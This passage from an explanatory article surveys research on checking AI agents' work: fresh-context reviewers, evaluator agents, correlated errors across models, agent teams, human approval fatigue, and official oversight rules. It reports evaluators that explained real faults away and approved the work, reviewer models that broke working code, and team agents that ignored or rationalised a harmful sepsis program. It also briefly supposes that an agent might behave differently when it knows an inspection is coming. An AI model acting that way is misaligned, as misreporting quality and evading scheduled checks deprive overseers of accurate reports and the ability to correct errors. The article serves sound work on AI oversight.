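The F1 score combines the other two figures and is high only if both are high. The new session that saw only the work scored highest, but only its lead over a second review in the same session is statistically robust. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance. Reviews in every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

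The first version of Song's paper made a stronger claim for the new session, which would have beaten all three alternatives if one same-session run had been included. Song excluded that run after finding that 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so he could no longer confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The new session came first in only one of its three runs, scoring 37.2% in that run and about 24% in the other two.

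The fresh context may not fully explain even the robust result. The new sessions wrote their reviews in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean, while the automatic scoring compared each finding with a Korean description. This mismatch may have lowered the new sessions' scores, or working in English, the language that dominates the model's training, may have raised them. If a review found a real defect that Song had not planted, the scoring also counted it as a false alarm.

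Song tried the method on his own draft, too. A new session found 15 errors, and a later one found ten problems with the references that the earlier session had missed, including invented co-authors. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper, an error a reviewer could have noticed only by opening that paper.

Khullar and colleagues have the stronger evidence that a model's own context biases its judgement, because they kept the work the same and changed little except where it appeared. Song's experiment is closer to what an agent's user needs, but it changed several things at once, used a single model and gave results that varied a lot between runs. Song's reviewers also had a harder task, because they had to point to each error, while Khullar's could suspect that a patch was faulty without locating the fault.

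A fresh session is still a sensible default because Song estimates that a review takes only about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more in a typical session that produces the work. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a tool at the company GA technologies that starts its reviewer agents without the main agent's conversation history. One kind of reviewer sees only the source code, while others also consult outside sources or the company's rules.

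### Evaluators that are too lenient or too strict

Anthropic used a separate evaluator agent when it had Claude build whole applications. Before each stage, the evaluator and the building agent agreed on what would count as finished. For one stage of a game-making program, the list had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would, and the stage failed if any grade fell below a fixed threshold.

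Anthropic says that Claude is a poor quality assurance agent "out of the box." In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but explained them away as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. An engineer read its logs to find where its judgement differed from his, then rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed bugs in parts of the application it had not explored thoroughly.

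So separating the evaluator from the builder did not remove the leniency. Anthropic's case for separation is that making a standalone evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. The engineer's corrections made the evaluator useful, so some of the judgement in the system was human.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator checked every stage of the build. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the stages and moved the evaluator to the end, because the newer model could do more of the work reliably alone. The evaluator still found gaps in a music program, where users could not drag clips along the timeline and the record button toggled without recording anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Checking at the end works for missing features, but a wrong assumption is harder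 to fix by then because other work may depend on it.

An evaluator can also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent allowed to run programs accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but it rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it tested only its own corrected version of the program, not the original.

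Reviewers that rewrite the work can do more damage. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program even if it found no fault.

| Draft by | Reviewed by | Passed before review | Passed after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
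|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably when it reviewed them, so a second look by the same model can help a lot when the first attempt leaves room for improvement. Some of the gain may have come from attempting the problem again, since the reviewer was also given the original problem. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke four times as many drafts as it fixed. In one case it replaced a working method with a more elaborate one that failed the tests.

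A different model is therefore not automatically a better reviewer. In this experiment, the most important factor seems to have been whether the reviewer was at least as good at the task as the writer. A harness could limit the damage by having reviewers report faults instead of rewriting the program, and by testing both the original and the revision before replacing the original. Xiang and colleagues also suggest asking the reviewer to first decide whether the draft needs changing.

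### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is most useful if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But reviewers may tend to overlook the same errors, perhaps because some are hard to see or because both reviewers learned the same false fact. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss an error is

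m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The product m₁m₂ is the share of errors that both reviewers would miss if they were independent, and the rest of the formula is the extra overlap from correlation. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, the product is 9% and the square root is 0.21. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 10.5 percentage points, so 19.5% of errors get past both reviewers, more than twice as many as if they were independent. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

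In a follow-up experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to models from other companies. In the first run, a new Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

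Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 57% of the errors, while two new Claude sessions found 43%. Some of this gain came from GPT-5.4 finding more errors than Claude on its own. The mixed pair found only about four percentage points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, which could be chance. With the same instructions, Claude scored higher on programs and GPT-5.4 on tutorials, so a team might choose its reviewer by the type of work.

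Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, as the percentage of errors found by either review that both found. The overlap was 52% between two new Claude sessions and 60% between a new session and a same-session review, so clearing the context seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude noticed. Between a new Claude session and GPT-5.4, the overlap was somewhat lower, at 46%. Part of that difference may come from how many errors each model found, and Song did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

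Larger studies have measured shared mistakes outside code review. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. With a correlation of 0.39, two reviewers who each missed 30% of errors would both miss about 17%.

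Given this correlation, Kohli calculates that the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, which is 9 divided by (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

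Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth four to six independent votes on similar tasks. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the errors the models shared may be disagreements with human readers about what a sentence implies. Code review has clearer right answers, and the correlation between models' errors could be different there.

Two reviewers can also agree on the same wrong answer, which is worse than missing an error because it looks like confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that in one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but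 their remaining mistakes may be harder for another good model to catch.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions: when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong together.

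Two reviewers may be less likely to miss the same mistake if they see different evidence than if they are different models, although none of these experiments compares the two approaches. If Claude and Gemini both receive a summary with the wrong lifespan for killifish, both may approve the budget for the mice. A reviewer that receives the article instead can find the mistake, even if it is another copy of the model that made it. At Three Mile Island, Mehler likewise read the instruments himself.

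### Agent teams in which nobody checks the whole

Many agents now work in teams, where each agent sees work that others have done, and this might provide some review automatically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that a missed case would be fatal.

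The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, and even if everyone else were discharged at $500, the average would already be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

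Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. An agent responsible for one part of the program often never ran the whole program on real data. If it noticed that the program would miss sick patients, it was more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all five models, the single agent's lead over the team averaged 24 points. The lead fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

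Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat closed part of the gap for the two most capable models but was unreliable overall.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change anyone's files. The most reliable arrangement added a document in which the manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both, the teams' results recovered to about the level of a single agent. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It may have led agents to make more cautious choices in their own parts of the program, but it did not make them test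 more often.

Results were less clear on a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A safety lead and a document together closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The teams' behaviour showed diffusion of responsibility, but this explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

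All the agents ran on Claude models, and each team used copies of one model, so the experiments do not show whether a reviewer running on another company's model would have spoken up. The single agent's choice also served as the standard, although a hospital might want a different balance between cost and missed cases. One clear advantage of the single agent was that it could not assume another agent would test the finished program.

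## When people should stop and inspect an agent's work

A person usually has to answer for an agent's work, no matter how many models review it. When a human worker goes home in the evening, the work stays unchanged until morning, which gives a supervisor time to inspect it. An agent that runs all night doesn't provide this break, so if it makes a mistake at six in the evening, it may have done fifteen hours of further work based on that mistake by nine the next morning.

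The agent also produces more than one person can read. If it works around the clock and its supervisor reviews for eight hours a day, the supervisor has to read three times as fast as the agent writes to keep up. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would take about seven years of full-time work, but nobody had to do this because Lean checked the proof.

More review points help only if somebody has time to examine the work at each one. Evidence from software companies suggests that people review work less attentively as agents produce more of it. A rough calculation suggests that errors reviewers cannot see may soon do more harm than a badly chosen review schedule.

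### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

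Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the number of pull requests grew from 100 to 310 for every 100 at the start. The number with a human comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

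So people did more careful reviewing in total, but not nearly enough to keep pace. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if each person can carefully review only a fairly fixed amount and clicks "approve" on the rest.

An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a correct change may need none. Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI's work less carefully than their colleagues'. Pull requests labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

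The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or the human reviews had never caught many serious faults. He and his colleagues treat the steady share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it excludes defects that nobody has noticed yet, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, so other companies may have had a different experience.

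Some teams limit the work instead. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) reports that some of its staff cap how much agents do per day so that people can engage with the results. One team leader also coached agents to save up their questions so that a person could answer them together. A daily cap gives the agent something like an end of day, but leaves it idle once it reaches the cap. Drawing on a programmer's experience, Hall's *Long-running coding agents* (2026) similarly recommends running only as many code-changing agents as the team can review.

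### Approving each action or stepping in

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of these requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are reading the requests carefully. Careful users could approve 93% of requests if that many were harmless, but someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

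Many users stop approving actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

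This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Among the reasons for interrupting, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were that the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Someone also has to be watching in order to step in. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A programmer can check a screen now and then for that long, but an overnight run continues while its supervisor sleeps. Anthropic's data on other companies' agents suggest that people supervise harder work less. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks both figures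 are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none.

Claude sometimes stops on its own to ask a question. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops don't require the supervisor to stay vigilant, and they can happen at any hour. However, they happen only when the agent is unsure, and the agent that misread the killifish's lifespan was sure of its reading.

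In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a shift from checks by people, who need to sleep, to evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This makes a morning review much faster. The supervisor still has to check whether the tests cover what matters, because an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

### A simple model of the review interval

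The following calculation uses invented figures. Suppose a person reviews an agent's work every T hours, and each review costs C dollars, including the reviewer's time and any delay to the agent. The agent makes λ errors per hour, and each does d dollars of damage per hour until somebody catches it. At each review, the reviewer catches a given error with probability p.

An error arrives, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the first chance to catch it comes after T/2 hours. It takes 1/p reviews on average to catch it, and each review after the first adds another T hours. The error therefore lasts T/2 + (1/p − 1)T hours, or T(1/p − 1/2). The total cost per hour is

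C/T + λdT(1/p − 1/2).

The first term falls as reviews become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(C / (λd(1/p − 1/2))).

Suppose a review costs $50, the agent makes one error every 50 hours (λ = 0.02), and each error does $100 of damage an hour. The best interval between reviews is then 7.1 hours if they catch every error and 4.1 hours if they catch half.

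| Hours between reviews | Cost per hour if reviews catch every error | Cost per hour if reviews catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51.00 | $53.00 |
| 4 | $16.50 | $24.50 |
| 8 | $14.25 | $30.25 |
| 24 | $26.08 | $74.08 |

The exact interval doesn't matter much. Reviewing half or twice as often as the ideal raises the cost by only 25%, which is fortunate because nobody knows λ or d precisely. Looking once a day is much worse, especially when reviews are unreliable. (An eight-hour shift comes out well here, but only because of the figures chosen.)

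In the same model, routine approval costs more than careful review. If the supervisor replaces a $50 review that catches half the errors with a $5 glance that catches 5%, the best interval between glances is 21 minutes, and the total cost is about $28 an hour, compared with $24.50 for the careful reviews. The $28 figure is too low, because the formula counts each glance as a fresh chance to catch the error, while someone who clicked past a problem at 10:00 will probably click past it again at 10:21.

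Stopping an agent can also do harm, just as hospital handovers can lose information. If one stop in 20 causes a mistake that costs $1,000, each stop adds an expected cost of $50. That doubles C to $100 and lengthens the best interval between stops from 7.1 hours to 10.

Now suppose the reviewer can't detect 30% of errors and always catches the rest. In 100 hours the agent makes two errors on average, of which the reviewer can't detect 0.6. Each undetectable error lasts an average of 50 hours before the work ends, so these errors cost 0.6 × 50 × $100, or $3,000, however often the reviewer looks. The detectable errors and the reviews cost only about $1,200 on the best schedule. Over 200 hours the undetectable errors would cost $12,000, because there would be twice as many and each would last twice as long.

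Past a certain point, then, money is better spent on a second reviewer who catches different errors than on more reviews by the first. If a second reviewer cut the blind share from 30% to 20%, that would save about $900 over 100 hours, before paying for the second reviewer. The saving would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

The damage an error does is rarely constant. A wrong lifespan does almost no harm while the agent is still taking notes, but far more once a schedule and a budget depend on it. This is a reason to review soon after an important decision instead of at even intervals. A team that estimates λ by counting the errors it finds will also underestimate it, because some errors go unnoticed.

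When p is 1, the review formula has the same form as one that John W. Young published in 1974 for how often a long computation should save its state. If saving takes C hours and the machine crashes every M hours on average, the best interval between saves is about √(2CM) hours. With a six-minute save and a crash every 20 hours, that is two hours. Young's formula omits p because a crash is obvious when it happens, whereas an agent can continue from a wrong assumption while appearing to succeed.

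### Fixed times, random times and events

Reviews at fixed times are easy to plan and shorten the average wait between an error and the next review. If reviews come every seven hours, that wait averages 3.5 hours. If they come completely at random but equally often, it averages seven hours, because random timing leaves some long gaps and an error is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one.

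Random timing is worth the longer average wait when someone can work around the schedule, as Kerviel did with his bank's month-end checks. Surprise audits exist to prevent this. An agent might also behave differently before an expected inspection if its context revealed the schedule, although an honest misreading doesn't depend on when reviews happen. A reasonable compromise is one review at a random moment in each seven-hour block, which raises the average wait only to about 4.1 hours, though the gap between two reviews could occasionally approach 14 hours.

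A person has to check an agent's action beforehand, rather than at the next review, when most of the damage would happen at once, as when the agent sends a wrong payment or deletes the only copy of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would produce about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough for a person to read properly. But the estimate comes from Claude's judgement of single actions, and a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. For example, a hundred small edits to a customer database are each easy to reverse until another company acts on the result.

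A change of plan is another good time to inspect an agent's work. Hall recommends splitting long tasks at decisions, for example when an investigation turns into a design or a design into code, and starting a new session with the facts established so far. In the killifish example, the supervisor would check the work when the agent rejected the fish and chose mice, and would then have only one claim to check.

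Repeated failure is the easiest sign for software to detect. Hall sets limits on time, tool use, the number of files changed and the number of approaches tried, and inspects any run that crosses one. He treats these limits as prompts to look, since a long run may be healthy. An agent may rightly spend twenty minutes on a slow test, but not on switching between two incompatible designs. If Hall can't review the run without replaying its whole transcript, he asks for a short record of what the agent has changed and verified, and starts a new task from that.

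Reviews triggered by events miss errors that cause no visible event. The shop's agent that deducted 40 items from every invoice never failed, changed its plan or did anything irreversible, so only a scheduled review would have found the problem. A team therefore needs some scheduled reviews, even if events trigger most of its stops.

### What official and company rules ask for

The most detailed official advice is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and advises organisations to define "checkpoints" where a person must approve an action. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own, such as purchases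 above a certain sum.

This largely agrees with Anthropic's argument that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent that such a rule would slow down, so it adds some credibility that a regulator with no product to sell reached a similar position.

IMDA also describes how approvals work in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent within a project. Permanent permission saves a lot of clicking, but it turns a repeated check into a single one. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a later command looks riskier, for example if a familiar download command now includes an instruction to write a file.

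CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. This follows IMDA's advice to keep requests short and make the risk clear, and it surely helps people who can't read the command. But if the explanation is wrong, the user approves something the agent isn't going to do. For high-risk actions, the reviewer should also see some of the original evidence, as Mehler did at Three Mile Island.

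IMDA suggests looking for two signs of routine approval, which are that reviewers rarely reject or change anything and that they respond very quickly. Both are easy to measure, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. If 3% of requests are faulty, a reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same rejection rate as one who rejects exactly the faulty ones. An organisation could find out more by occasionally inserting a harmless request with a known fault and counting how often reviewers catch it, which would also give an estimate of p for the formula.

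IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default if the person who must approve it is unreachable. An agent running overnight may then wait for hours, which will tempt its owner to widen its permissions. It would be better to let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the approval.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

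The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but doesn't specify how often people should check. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, no matter how long it ran.

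An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Microsoft has approached the problem by drafting rules for its models. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, meant to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The company had opened the draft to consultation and had not yet used it in training. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around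 the rules.

The rule about failing could make supervision easier. An agent that stops and reports a blocked permission gives the supervisor a useful moment to review its work, which they would miss if the agent quietly got around the block. The rule about shutdown, like Nadella's emergency brake, helps only once somebody suspects a problem.
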